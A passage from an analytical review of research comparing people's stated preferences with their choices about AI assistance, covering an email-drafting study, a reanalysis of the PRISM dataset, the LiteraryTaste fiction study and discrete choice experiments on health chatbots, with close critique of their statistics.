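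With only sixteen scenarios, the correlations are imprecise. A standard approximation gives 95% ranges of about 0.14 to 0.84 for effort and −0.50 to 0.50 for urgency. These ranges are rough, and probably too wide because they treat the influence of the other factors as noise, but a moderate effect of urgency is hard to rule out. Recruiting more people would not fix this. Each combination of factors had only one description, so any oddity in its wording counts as an effect of the factors.

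In the low-effort scenarios, an analyst wants yesterday's slides again or a manager wants to know whether a dashboard is up to date, so there is hardly anything to draft. The high-effort scenarios require reports, plans and impact analyses, which is the kind of writing people use AI for. So the study probably does show, unsurprisingly, that people want more help when there is more to write.

### How the ranking was obtained

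The mean ranks of urgency and effort differ by 0.12, or six places in total across 50 people. If three people who ranked urgency just above effort had swapped them, the two would have tied.

The form may have produced a difference that small. A screenshot in the study's appendix shows the factors in a numbered list: urgency, effort, sender importance, and routine or novel. The group's ranking, as the researchers later used it, has the same order. This may be a coincidence, but people who aren't sure how to rank four items may well leave them roughly as they find them.

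The wording is a bigger problem, because people answered different questions in the comparisons and on the form. In the comparisons, they chose which email they would prefer AI help with. On the form, they said how important each factor was "in terms of an email worth drafting", with no mention of AI. Someone could say that an urgent email is the one most worth drafting and still prefer AI help with a long quarterly report, without contradicting themselves.

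In independent research, *You Don't Need to Answer Right Away!*, Giurge and Bohns found that people who receive non-urgent work emails overestimate how quickly the senders expect a reply. This makes it plausible that urgency comes to mind too easily when people think about their inbox, in line with the focusing illusion. The same tendency could also have weakened the experiment, because people may have felt some pressure to answer the emails that the researchers had classed as not urgent.

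### Reasons given at once and in retrospect

The researchers' main evidence for salience is that people mentioned urgency in 20.3% of the reasons they wrote right after a choice, but in 66% of their reflections at the end. The researchers suggest that urgent emails are easy to remember because they are stressful, and that "I had a deadline" sounds more professional than "I wanted to avoid the work".

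Other research gives some support for trusting earlier accounts more. *Cognitive processes of scientific problem-solving while using simulations* notes that people may add, remove or alter steps when they describe their thinking afterwards. In *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making*, hindsight bias was more prominent when students looked back on a simulated case than when they talked through it as it happened. But the email study has no accounts given while people were choosing. Even its immediate reasons came after the choice, so they could be rationalisations too.

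The two percentages also measure different things. One is a share of 750 short reasons, which contained 1.03 themes on average. The other is a share of 50 answers to a question that invited a list, with "factor1, factor2, factor3" as its sample answer. These answers contained 2.82 themes on average, and nearly every theme appeared in a larger share of them than of the short reasons.

| Theme | Reasons at the moment of choice | Later reflections |
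|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 20.3% | 66% |
| Complexity | 14.7% | 26% |
| Saving time or effort | 11.2% | 32% |
| Urgency as a share of all themes mentioned | 20% | 23% |

As a share of everything people mentioned, urgency rose only from 20% to 23%. Mentions of saving time or effort nearly tripled, much like mentions of urgency. (The theme labels are not identical in the two sets, because a language model sorted each set under its own list of themes, with the researchers checking the results.)

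The gap between 20.3% and 66% could arise even if nobody misremembered, because the first figure is a share of reasons and the second is a share of participants. If every participant had cited urgency in 3 of their 15 reasons, it would appear in 20% of the reasons, but 100% of participants could truthfully list it as a factor at the end.

Urgency was also the most common single theme in the immediate reasons. People cited it for a fifth of their choices, yet its correlation was about 0. They may have misjudged their own motives. Or some may have wanted AI for urgent emails to save time, while others avoided it because they would have no time to check the draft, and these preferences could cancel out in an average over 50 people. Chen and colleagues list both poor self-insight and this kind of context dependence among the explanations for a weak match between stated and revealed preferences,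 but a pooled correlation cannot separate the two.

Asking people to explain every choice may also have changed what they chose. *The Fewer Reasons, the More You Like It!*, a study of how people judge image quality, describes earlier experiments in which people who explained their choices paid more attention to less important attributes, and put less emphasis on the most important one, than people who decided silently. If that carries over to email, effort would matter even more to users who choose without giving a reason.

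### Stated weights against weights from choices

The researchers tried to predict the choices with three weighted sums of the factors, to measure how much a developer would lose because of the mismatch. The stated weights come from the final ranking, and the behavioural weights come from the correlations.

| Rule | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
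| Stated | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 57.7% |
| Equal | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 58.9% |
| Behavioural | 0 | 55 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 61.3% |

Always guessing that people chose the email listed first in each pair in the data, which was the more common outcome, would have been right 55.2% of the time.

In one of the study's emails, your director wants the latest timeline slide for a call in an hour and only needs the percentages updated. In another, the same director wants the full quarterly summary for a meeting next week. Both are routine requests from an important sender, but the slide is urgent and easy, while the summary is neither.

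With the stated weights, the slide gets 40 + 20 + 10 = 70 points and the summary gets 30 + 20 + 10 = 60, so the assistant would offer to help with the slide. With the behavioural weights, the slide gets 22.5 + 22.5 = 45 and the summary gets 55 + 22.5 + 22.5 = 100, so it would offer to help with the summary. The summary is the more sensible choice, as there is little point in drafting a message that consists of an attachment.

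But the stated weights exaggerate the differences in what people said. The researchers assigned 40 and 30 by the order of the factors, ignoring how close their mean ranks were. If each person's first choice gets 40 points, the second 30 and so on, urgency averages 29.4 points and effort 28.2. Urgency's lead shrinks from 10 points on the slide to 1.2. These weights are fairly close to equal, so a developer who used them would hardly be following an "inverted" preference.

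Stated weights correctly predicted 9 fewer of the 750 choices than equal weights did. But equal weights leave 27 of the 120 possible pairs tied, including the slide and the summary, at 75 points each. If all pairs came up equally often, the equal-weight rule made no prediction for about 170 choices, and how those ties were broken could easily account for the difference of 9.

The behavioural weights did better than the stated weights by 27 choices, a difference the researchers report as statistically significant. However, the behavioural weights had an advantage over the stated ones because the researchers derived them from correlations in the same 750 choices used to test them.

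The researchers also ran a fairer test, training machine learning models on part of the data and testing them on the rest. The simplest model, a logistic regression, learns one weight per factor from people's choices, much like a small reward model. It correctly predicted 58.0% of the held-out choices, about two more than the stated weights did but fewer than the equal weights did. The best model, a random forest (a combination of many small decision trees), reached 60.5%. Its other reported scores imply that it picked the first-listed email more than three quarters of the time, so part of its lead probably came from favoring that position and not from better weights.

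Even this test was lenient, because the same people and the same 16 emails appeared on both sides of the split. Choices may still be the better source of weights for this task, but 750 choices were not enough to establish that.

### The users who seemed to have it backwards

The researchers also calculated how well each person's stated ranking matched the preferences implied by their choices. The average correlation was 0.113 among people comfortable with AI and −0.550 among people with low comfort, whose stated rankings therefore tended to run opposite to the preferences their choices implied. The researchers suggest that uncomfortable users feel more need to justify asking for help.

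Four factors and 15 choices per person are weak evidence for this conclusion. Ordering four items at random would often produce a correlation far from 0 for one individual, so the size of the group matters, and the chart's caption doesn't give it. If the low-comfort group had four people, guessing would produce an average at least as far from 0 as −0.55 roughly 7% of the time. The researchers also tried splitting people by AI use and by email volume, which made it more likely that some split would show a large correlation by chance. The comfortable group showed little self-insight either, since 0.113 is barely better than guessing.

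### Imagined help and real offers

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared what people said they would do with what people did on 24 short tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming Olympic medallists. One group said whether they would prefer to do each task alone or with AI, and another group did the tasks with a chatbot available. Nobody in the study wrote an email or saw a draft.

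| | Said they would use AI | Used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easier versions | 20% | 38% |
| Harder versions | 46% | 57% |
| All tasks | 33% | 47% |

Difficulty mattered in both groups, which supports the email study's main finding. But difficulty changed what people said by 26 percentage points and what they did by only 19. Choices between imagined emails could overstate the role of effort in the same way.

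People's choices to use AI are also an imperfect guide to what helps them. In a second experiment by Yu and colleagues, people expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. On the easier versions of the tasks, it made them about 10 seconds slower. An assistant that learned from every click would learn to offer help even when it slows the user down.

The email study also forced people to pick one email from each pair, so its data cannot show whether they wanted help with both or neither, which an assistant needs to know when deciding whether to interrupt. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), most people made the same choice for both emails they wrote: 175 of 228 participants clicked a "Generate Draft" button both times, and 27 never clicked it. The Americans who declined mostly wanted to sound like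 themselves or doubted the quality of AI writing, and none of the four factors in the email study covers either reason.

Whether people want help may also depend on when it is offered. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional programmers for five days as an assistant made 229 unprompted offers to improve their code. The programmers engaged with 52% of the offers that came at natural breaks, such as just after saving a finished piece of work to the project, and dismissed 62% of those that came in the middle of a task. The suggestions also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Still, a description of an email's urgency and effort leaves out whether its recipient is busy with something else.

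*Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) separates events that prompt an assistant to check whether help might be useful from conditions that decide whether it should offer any. An email's length or complexity could be one of those conditions. The assistant might check when the user opens a reply, then offer a draft only if there is a lot to write. This is a reasonable use of the email study, and it doesn't assume that users are wrong about their own preferences.

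*Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) also distinguishes when to offer help from what help to offer. The email study covers only when to offer it. Its four factors describe the user's situation and don't depend on how good the draft is. A reward model compares two responses to the same request, so the request's urgency and the effort it takes are the same for both and don't affect the comparison. Someone could misjudge how much deadlines affect their wish for help and still know that they want a short draft with the right dates.

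## The PRISM dataset: survey priorities compared with ratings of responses

CoVal and the email study both used invented requests. The requests in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, are more realistic because participants wrote their own prompts. Participants first filled in a survey about what they wanted from an AI and later rated AI models' answers to their prompts, so researchers can compare their stated priorities with the responses they rated highly.

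### The survey and the conversations

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In the survey, participants used sliders to show how much they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". The statements covered eight attributes, seven of which came up again in the conversations: factuality, helpfulness, fluency, safety, diversity of viewpoints, creativity, and whether responses reflect the participant's own values. The software recorded each slider position as a number from 0 to 100 but didn't show participants the number, so that they wouldn't anchor on their earlier ones.

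Kirk and colleagues then asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about the participant's values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening prompt. The participant rated each answer on another slider, from "Terrible" (1) to "Perfect" (100), and continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. Afterwards they rated that model's first response on the seven attributes, rated how much each attribute had mattered in choosing it, and wrote comments on the conversation.

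Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the survey answers and these later ratings of attributes, and suggested several explanations. Someone who says they care about safety may find it hard to describe their preferences in the abstract, or may say what they think researchers want to hear. They may focus on other qualities once they see the responses. They may also find all four responses equally unsafe, or never discuss anything dangerous. In the last two cases, the survey answer can still be accurate, because someone who only asks for recipes can care a great deal about safety without it affecting their ratings.

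### Comparing responses to the same prompt

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published a reanalysis of the ratings of whole responses. They excluded responses of one or two words, leaving 29,347 first-turn responses that 1,396 people had rated in 7,978 conversations. People distinguished between responses, as the gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated response to a prompt was typically 52 points.

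The comparison is always between responses to the same prompt, rated by the same person. Otherwise a generous rater who happened to ask questions that need long answers would make length look more valuable than it is. The regression is

s = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₂x₁₂ + μ + π + ε

Here s is the rating of a response. Each conversation has its own α, which accounts for how generous the rater is and how difficult the prompt is. The features x₁ to x₁₂ are properties of the text that a computer can measure, and β₁ to β₁₂ are their weights. The terms μ and π adjust for which model wrote the response and where it appeared on the screen, and ε is the unexplained remainder.

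Chen and colleagues measured each feature in standard deviations, so a weight is the number of rating points associated with a fairly typical difference in that feature between responses to the same prompt. They designed seven of the features as rough text proxies for the seven attributes in the survey. The survey did not cover the other five.

| Feature of the text | Attribute it stands for | Average stated importance | Rating points per standard deviation |
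|---|---|---|---|
| Length | none | | 5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt ("relevance") | helpfulness | 89.6 | 3.69 |
| Lists, headings and bold lines | none | | 1.93 |
| Absence of cut-offs, repetition and similar defects | fluency | 86.8 | 1.58 |
| Similarity to the participant's description of themselves | values | 54.2 | 0.83 |
| Phrases such as "some argue" | diversity | 76.0 | 0.65 |
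| Positive tone | none | | 0.19 |
| Validation, such as "great question" | none | | 0.09 |
| Caution markers, such as "be careful" | safety | 80.5 | 0.05 |
| Variety of vocabulary | creativity | 69.8 | −0.07 |
| Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | factuality | 88.7 | −0.51 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | none | | −2.14 |

For example, if two responses are otherwise alike, the one that is one standard deviation longer and has one standard deviation more refusal language should score 5.56 − 2.14 = 3.42 points higher.

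The weight on length is hard to interpret because the responses were so short. Kirk and colleagues had told the models to write no more than about 50 words, partly to keep length from influencing the ratings, and the median response in the reanalysis has 57. In a response that short, twenty more words may well add a second reason or a useful example. It doesn't follow that people would reward padding in a 900-word answer, and adjusting for length in longer responses is a separate problem. About 13% of the responses were also cut off mid-sentence by a technical limit. The weight on length was higher for longer prompts and for controversial topics, where people presumably had more use for a full answer.

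All twelve features together leave most of the variation in ratings unexplained. The identity of the model and the response's position on the screen accounted for 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding the features raised this only to 25.6%. In later turns, participants rated two responses from the same model, which is closer to the comparison a reward model makes during training. The weights from the first turn correctly predicted the preferred response in 54.8% of these pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

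### Three ways to measure an attribute

Participants gave safety an average importance of 80.5 and factuality 88.7. Yet caution markers made almost no difference to ratings, and participants rated responses with many numbers and names half a point lower. This looks like a gap between what people say they value and how they rate responses, but only if these features capture what people mean by safe and factual.

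Chen and colleagues compared the features with participants' own ratings of the response they had chosen, and found that the features mostly did not match the ratings. Caution markers had almost no relation to how safe people thought a response was (−0.01, where 0 is no relation). The density of numbers and names, which was meant to measure how factual and informative a response was, had almost no relation to that rating either (0.01). This is not surprising, since an invented date counts as much as a real one. Response length was more closely related to the same rating, at 0.09. Responses with lists and headings tended to be rated more helpful, and refusals less helpful.

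When people rewarded length, they may partly have been rewarding perceived factuality. This is more likely because the survey statement combines "factual" with "informative", and a longer response can easily be more informative without being more accurate. Nobody in either study checked whether the responses were true.

To compare priorities with ratings, Chen and colleagues first had to deal with people who called everything important. A 90 for safety means one thing from a person who gave everything else 60 and another from a person who gave everything else 100. They therefore subtracted each person's average from their seven answers and divided by the spread. They then let the weight on a feature depend on the resulting priority:

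weight for person i on attribute k = βₖ + γₖSᵢₖ

S is the person's relative priority and γ is the alignment. If γ is 0, people who put an attribute first reward it no more than anyone else. The largest of the seven γ values was 0.69, for helpfulness. A person whose priority for helpfulness was one standard deviation above the average of their own priorities would give relevance a weight of 3.69 + 0.69 = 4.38. But the 0.69 was not statistically significant after correcting for testing seven attributes, and the average γ across the seven was 0.09, with a 95% interval of −0.08 to 0.25.

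Chen and colleagues then measured the same attributes in two other ways. The first combines all twelve features, weighting each by how well it predicted people's perceptions of the attribute. On this measure, length counts toward factuality because people tended to perceive longer responses as more factual. The second is the average score that other participants gave the model on that attribute. It ignores the text of the response, so every response from the same model gets the same score. Chen and colleagues built both measures from the answers of a random half of the participants and tested them on the other half, so that they never used a person's perceptions to explain that person's own ratings.

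| Measure of the attributes | Average alignment, tested alone | Average alignment, tested together | 95% interval, tested together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text proxies | 0.08 | 0.00 | −0.17 to 0.15 |
| Combined features | 0.42 | 0.33 | −0.10 to 0.56 |
| Other people's perceptions of the model | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.15 to 1.13 |

(The intervals come from repeating the whole procedure on resampled participants.)

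People's stated priorities seem unrelated to their ratings with text proxies, but clearly linked to them with other people's perceptions. The difference of 0.85 between the two results had the same sign in all 50 random splits of the participants. The result for combined features isn't clearly different from either of the others, so the steady rise in the table could be partly due to chance.

Measured by other people's perceptions, the alignment was strongest for helpfulness (1.50) and fluency (1.43) and weakest for values (0.17). The low figure for values makes sense, since other people's feeling that a model reflects their values is little evidence that it reflects yours.

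Chen and colleagues wrote an analysis plan in advance but did not register it publicly. The plan included the test with text proxies and, as a secondary check, a test with other people's perceptions. They added the combined features and the comparison of all three measures later, so this comparison needs repeating on new data.

### Checking for a general quality effect

Models that people rated highly on one attribute usually got high ratings on all of them, with an average correlation between attributes of 0.92 across the 21 models. The alignment might therefore have nothing to do with particular attributes, and might arise because people who put helpfulness or fluency first distinguish more sharply between good and bad models.

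If general quality explained the whole result, it shouldn't matter which attribute is paired with which priority. Chen and colleagues tried wrong pairings, such as testing whether people who prioritised one attribute favoured models that others found strong on a different one. Over six sets of wrong pairings, the average alignment was −0.06 and the highest was 0.28, far below the 0.93 for the correct pairing. They also subtracted each model's average across all seven attributes, leaving only its particular strengths and weaknesses. The alignment fell to 0.29 but remained clearly above zero. General quality therefore can't account for the whole result.

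It is less clear why other people's perceptions worked so much better than the text. They may be closer to what participants had in mind when they answered the survey. They are also averages over many ratings, which makes them less noisy than any measure of a single short response. The combined features were meant to capture perceptions too, but their correlations with the perceptions of new participants were only between 0.01 and 0.12. A better measure of how people perceive each response might have closed much of the gap.

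The models' age may also matter. Some of the 21 models in PRISM repeated themselves or invented the user's next message, so people who cared about fluency had many chances to show it in their ratings. Assistants in 2026 rarely fail in these ways, and the differences between them might match the survey attributes less closely.

A score that is the same for all of an assistant's responses can help explain which assistant a person will like, but developers cannot use it in training to decide which of two responses from that assistant to reward.

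### Requests for longer or shorter answers

After each conversation, PRISM participants wrote comments in which they could also say what they wanted. Chen and colleagues searched these comments for requests about length, such as complaints that an answer was too wordy or needed more detail. They found that 7% of participants had asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% had asked at least once for longer ones.

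People who asked for shorter answers more often also tended to give length less weight in their ratings. For each rated conversation, Chen and colleagues took the share of the person's other conversations that included a request for shorter answers and subtracted the share that included a request for longer ones. An increase from 0 to 1 in this difference went with a drop of 6.16 in the weight on length. If one person asked for a shorter answer in one of five other conversations, and another asked for a longer answer in one of five, their weights on length would differ by about 2.5 points, nearly half the average weight of 5.56. But even the person who asked for a shorter answer would usually still rate longer answers higher.

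People might have made these requests because of the responses they had just rated, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test using only requests from earlier conversations. The effect was smaller (−3.50) but still clear. Oddly, requests in the same conversation had no detectable relation to its ratings. Perhaps people asked for more detail when all four answers were short, and so had no long answer to rate highly. This analysis was also exploratory, and the search for requests was crude. An independent coder judged that about three quarters of the requests it found were genuine, and that it missed roughly four out of five genuine requests.

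The relative priorities from the survey added no detectable information about the weight on length. This isn't much of a failure, since the survey didn't ask about length and a person who wants factual answers doesn't have to want long ones. Kirk and colleagues provided a box for other wishes, and several of the 332 people who used it asked for short, concise or even blunt answers, so people can apparently state a preference about length when they have the chance. A slider for length would be easy to add to a survey, but PRISM cannot show how well it would work.

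### Reasons for choosing a response

After each conversation, participants rated statements such as "I chose this response because it was well-written". Chen and colleagues found that these stated reasons had little relation to measured features of the responses. On a scale where 0 is no relation, the figure was 0.03 for the text measure used as a proxy for the same attribute and 0.05 for length. The reasons were more closely related to participants' own ratings of the response on the same attribute, at 0.55. This link was stronger for creativity than for the other attributes.

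Some of this agreement is weak evidence, because participants gave both ratings in the same sitting, about the same response and in nearly the same words, so they could easily make them consistent. The ratings agreed less for safety. People gave the chosen responses higher marks for safety than for any other attribute, but those marks were only weakly related (0.20) to whether they gave safety as a reason for their choice. Presumably most responses were safe enough that safety rarely affected which one people chose, much like coherence in HelpSteer2.

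These results are consistent with people being able to describe an impression without knowing what caused it. If people had no idea which qualities they valued, it would be hard to explain the link between their priorities and other people's perceptions of the models. Poor measurement therefore accounts for at least part of the apparent gap in PRISM. But people may well lack insight into what makes a response seem factual or helpful to them, and the reasons they gave showed little sign that length or lists mattered. A developer could reasonably use a survey like this to choose which qualities to work on, but it would be a poor basis for deciding how much weight to give word count or formatting.

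### Predicting ratings in a new conversation

Because a real link can still be too weak to be useful, Chen and colleagues tried to predict which of two responses a person would rate higher in a conversation they had held back. Their baseline, a pooled model that uses the same weights for everyone, got 65.8% of pairs right. They then added different kinds of information about the person.

| Information added to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
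|---|---|---|
| Survey priorities, applied to text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Survey priorities, applied to other people's perceptions | 0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| The person's own description of the AI they want | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Comments from other conversations, mainly about length | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Feature weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
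| Liking for particular models, learned from the person's other ratings | 0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| No personal information, but a more flexible pooled model | 1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points is 13 more correct predictions in 10,000. This gain could be due to chance, because Chen and colleagues made twelve such comparisons without adjusting the intervals for the number of comparisons. Improving the model for all users raised accuracy more than eight times as much as anything they learned about the individual user.

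Both the survey and the ratings did badly in this experiment. Learning a person's weights from how that person rated responses in other conversations worked no better than ignoring the person. Anyone who takes this result as a reason to ignore what users say would have to ignore their ratings too.

The likely cause is a shortage of data. Chen and colleagues found lasting differences between people, especially in how much they rewarded length. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter responses, other things being equal. But a typical participant rated only about 21 first-turn responses, very few for estimating twelve weights. When Chen and colleagues randomly split each person's conversations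 in half and estimated the weights separately from each half, the average correlation between the two sets was 0.02. The correlations were about as low in simulations where people truly differed by as much as Chen and colleagues had found.

Someone who uses an assistant every day would leave far more evidence than this. But more ratings per person might help less than hoped, because people don't always judge the same response the same way twice. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 530 of the participants, also found that training on an individual's ratings gained little over training on everyone's.

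### The order of the questions

The order of the items on the form may have influenced the ranking in the email study. PRISM is a better test of this because each participant saw the survey statements in a random order. Order had little or no effect on PRISM's slider ratings. Moving an attribute from the first position to any other changed its average importance by at most 1.4 points out of 100, and the differences as a whole were not statistically significant.

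Salience could still have influenced the survey in other ways. For example, every participant read a statement that named safety, so if naming an attribute makes people rate it as more important, it did so for everyone. Testing this would require a group that wasn't reminded of safety. Participants also described their ideal AI in their own words, and factuality and harmlessness were among the main themes, which suggests that at least some people think of these qualities without a slider. Kirk and colleagues suggest that other qualities catch people's attention during a conversation, but this is also untested because nobody measured what participants were looking at or thinking about.

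Alignment between priorities and text proxies was also not detectably higher among participants who were very familiar with language models than among those who were not, although one might expect people who use chatbots often to know better what they want from them.

### A second test with fiction

In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for creative writing. They hired 60 readers through the freelance site Upwork and asked about their reading habits, favourite genres and reasons for reading. The readers also rated the importance of 12 qualities, such as rich characters and an original style. Each reader then read 100 pairs of excerpts of about 150 words and picked the one they preferred in each pair. Most of the excerpts came from novels, poems and amateur stories, and language models wrote the rest.

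Chung and colleagues concluded that stated preferences had limited use. Their best method using survey answers correctly predicted 62.4% of held-out choices by readers in the training data. A model trained separately for each reader, on 90 of that reader's choices, predicted 75.7%. That looks like a strong case for collecting choices instead of survey answers.

The 75.7% is probably too high, though. Chung and colleagues tested each reader's model after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best test accuracy. Each test had at most ten pairs, so luck can change the accuracy a lot. A model that guessed at random, independently in each round, would average about 74% accuracy in its best round. Successive rounds of real training produce similar results, so the inflation must be smaller, but it could account for much of the 13-point lead.

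A simpler method, logistic regression, had no such advantage. Trained on the same 90 choices per reader, it predicted 62.4% of the rest, the same as the best method with survey answers. (Chung and colleagues also used test results to decide when to stop training the survey-based method, but with hundreds of choices in each test, which leaves less room for luck.)

The survey-based method starts from weights that all readers share and uses each reader's answers only to adjust them. Its accuracy may therefore come mostly from general taste, so the result doesn't show that a survey is as good as 90 choices. A comparison without the survey answers would show how much they added, but Chung and colleagues don't report one for individual readers. Another of their tests allows a rough estimate. A language model given no information about the readers predicted the majority's choice about two thirds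 of the time. Given how often the three readers of each pair agreed, that would amount to roughly 60% of individual choices. With a reader's survey answers and demographics, the same model predicted 61.4%, so this information may have added only a percentage point or two. The model also predicted 61.4% with a profile of the reader based on 90 of their choices.

Chung and colleagues suggest that their questions may have missed what matters, that 60 readers may be too few to learn from, or that the survey answers may contradict the choices. The questions fit the task only loosely. Knowing that someone likes cookbooks does little to predict which of two fragments of fiction they will prefer, and 150 words leave little room for the gripping plot a reader might want. There were signs of agreement where the questions and the excerpts overlapped. Chung and colleagues grouped the readers by their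 choices, and in one group of nine, whose choices tended to favour suspense, every reader had said they enjoyed crime, mystery or thrillers.

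## Choice experiments on chatbot accuracy, price and privacy

The fiction excerpts in LiteraryTaste differed in so many ways that it is hard to learn much about any one quality from a reader's choice between them. Researchers can avoid this problem by describing the options instead of showing them. For example, they might ask people to choose between a chatbot that is 90% accurate and costs 15 yuan a month and a free one that is 70% accurate. They can then estimate from many such choices how much accuracy is worth to people, without asking them how important it is.

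Researchers call this a discrete choice experiment or, especially in marketing, conjoint analysis. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) lists studies that used the method to research immigration, medical treatments, care robots for older adults and the interfaces of generative AI systems.

### From choices to weights

A typical experiment has four steps:

1. The researcher picks a few attributes, such as price and accuracy, and gives each two or more levels, such as 0, 5 and 10 yuan.
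2. The researcher combines the levels into imaginary products. There are usually far too many combinations to use, so the researcher selects a set in which the attributes vary as independently as possible.
3. Each participant sees several choice sets, usually with two products and the option of taking neither.
4. The researcher fits a formula called the conditional logit to the choices.

The formula gives each option j a value V, which is a weighted sum of its attributes, and converts the values into probabilities:

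P(j) = exp(Vⱼ) / (exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(Vₘ))

Here m is the number of options in the choice set. Researchers use the term "coefficients" for the weights in V. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

The second step gives choice experiments their advantage over ratings of real responses. In HelpSteer2, the weights on helpfulness and correctness were hard to separate. In a well-designed choice experiment, the accurate chatbots are cheap about as often as they are expensive, so the weights on accuracy and price can be estimated separately.

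Researchers disagree about whether to call the results revealed or stated preferences. Participants do choose between particular options, but most economists classify the method as stated preference because nobody receives the product they pick. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) claims that choice experiments are more reliable than other stated-preference methods because they simulate realistic trade-offs.

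### A health chatbot for 20 yuan a month

For *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health* (2025), gynaecologists recruited 957 patients at a hospital in Hebei, China, between December 2022 and February 2023. The researchers described hypothetical chatbots by six attributes, whose levels allowed 3,200 combinations. They used 25 of these combinations and gave each woman seven choice sets.

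| Attribute | Levels compared | Difference in V | Published importance | Importance with the full price range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practicality | very impractical, very practical | 1.085 | 28% | 19% |
| Accuracy | 60%, 100% | 0.940 | 24% | 17% |
| Ease of understanding | "harder to understand", "very easy to understand" | 0.907 | 24% | 16% |
| Content | gender knowledge, knowledge of diseases | 0.751 | 19% | 13% |
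| Monthly price | 20 yuan, free | 1.900 | 2% | 34% |
| Collection of questions and answers | yes, no | 0.080 | 2% | 1% |

The 0.940 for accuracy is the difference in value between a chatbot that is always right and one that is right 60% of the time. If two chatbots differ only in this way, the formula predicts that people will choose the more accurate one 72% of the time. For ease of understanding, the 0.907 gives 71% by the same formula.

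These women valued one particular improvement in accuracy about as much as one particular improvement in ease of understanding, which doesn't mean that the two attributes were equally important to them. A chatbot with 90% accuracy had a value of 0.637 relative to one with 60%, so if the researchers had offered nothing below 90%, the difference for accuracy would have been about 0.3. Ease of understanding would then have looked three times as important as accuracy, even though the women's preferences were the same.

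(The least clear chatbots were either "harder to understand" or "difficult to understand", and the women did not clearly prefer one to the other. The labels may have been difficult to understand themselves.)

The price coefficient was −0.095 per yuan, so 100% accuracy was worth 0.940 / 0.095, or about 9.9 yuan a month ($1.40). Price was the most important of the six attributes, since it changes V by 1.9 over the 20 yuan that the experiment covered. The researchers mistakenly concluded that cost was relatively unimportant because they used the effect of a single yuan for price, but the difference between the best and worst levels for every other attribute. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 27 studies including this one, gives the correct rule for attributes like price, which is to multiply the coefficient by the range. Even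 so, its table lists effectiveness as the most important attribute in the Hebei study.

After the correction, the formula predicts that only 28% of these women would choose an always accurate chatbot for 20 yuan ($2.80) over a free one that is 60% accurate, other things being equal. They may have been unable to spare the money, or reading "60%" on a questionnaire may not have made them think of the harm a wrong answer about an infection could do.

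### Importance without a range

Suppose that each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.0235 to a chatbot's value, which is the Hebei figure spread evenly over 40 points. A chatbot with 99% accuracy would get 71% of the choices against one with 60%, but only 50.6% against one with 98%. Accuracy matters a great deal in the first comparison and hardly at all in the second, although the person values each point equally. (Real values needn't follow a straight line. Going from 98% to 99% also halves the number of wrong answers, which a hospital might care about very much.)

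A 0-to-100 slider for rating the importance of accuracy does not specify how much accuracy varies among the available options. This matters when an analyst scores the best option 10 and the worst 0 on each attribute, because even a small difference then fills the whole scale. To compensate, an attribute's weight should shrink in proportion to its range. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber found that people adjusted their weights too little when the range changed. The shortfall was larger when people judged the weights directly than when the weights were estimated by regression.

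Von Nitzsch and Weber measured the adjustment with an index that is 0 if people ignore the range and 1 if they adjust for it fully. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives their results as from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. Other experiments had similar results. In five of the six by Beattie and Baron (1991), the range made no difference to the weights. In the sixth, which used made-up scales that participants couldn't relate to anything they knew, it made a substantial difference.

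Monat shows what can go wrong with an example of three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The most expensive car, an Accord, is the best on everything but price. The scores below use these weights.

| Car | Price | No adjustment (index 0) | Partial adjustment (index 0.62) | Full adjustment (index 1) |
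|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord | $16,100 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| Saturn | $16,000 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Cavalier | $15,900 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 1.8 |

Without an adjustment, the buyer gets the worst car to save $200, and a partial adjustment is not quite enough to prevent this. Monat built the example to produce this result, and concedes that poor adjustment often doesn't affect the final decision.

Monat proposes keeping people's importance weights unchanged and setting each scale's endpoints at the best and worst values the person can imagine. The three prices would then get nearly the same score. HelpSteer2's ratings from 0 to 4 work somewhat like this, since a coherent response gets a 4 for coherence regardless of the response next to it.

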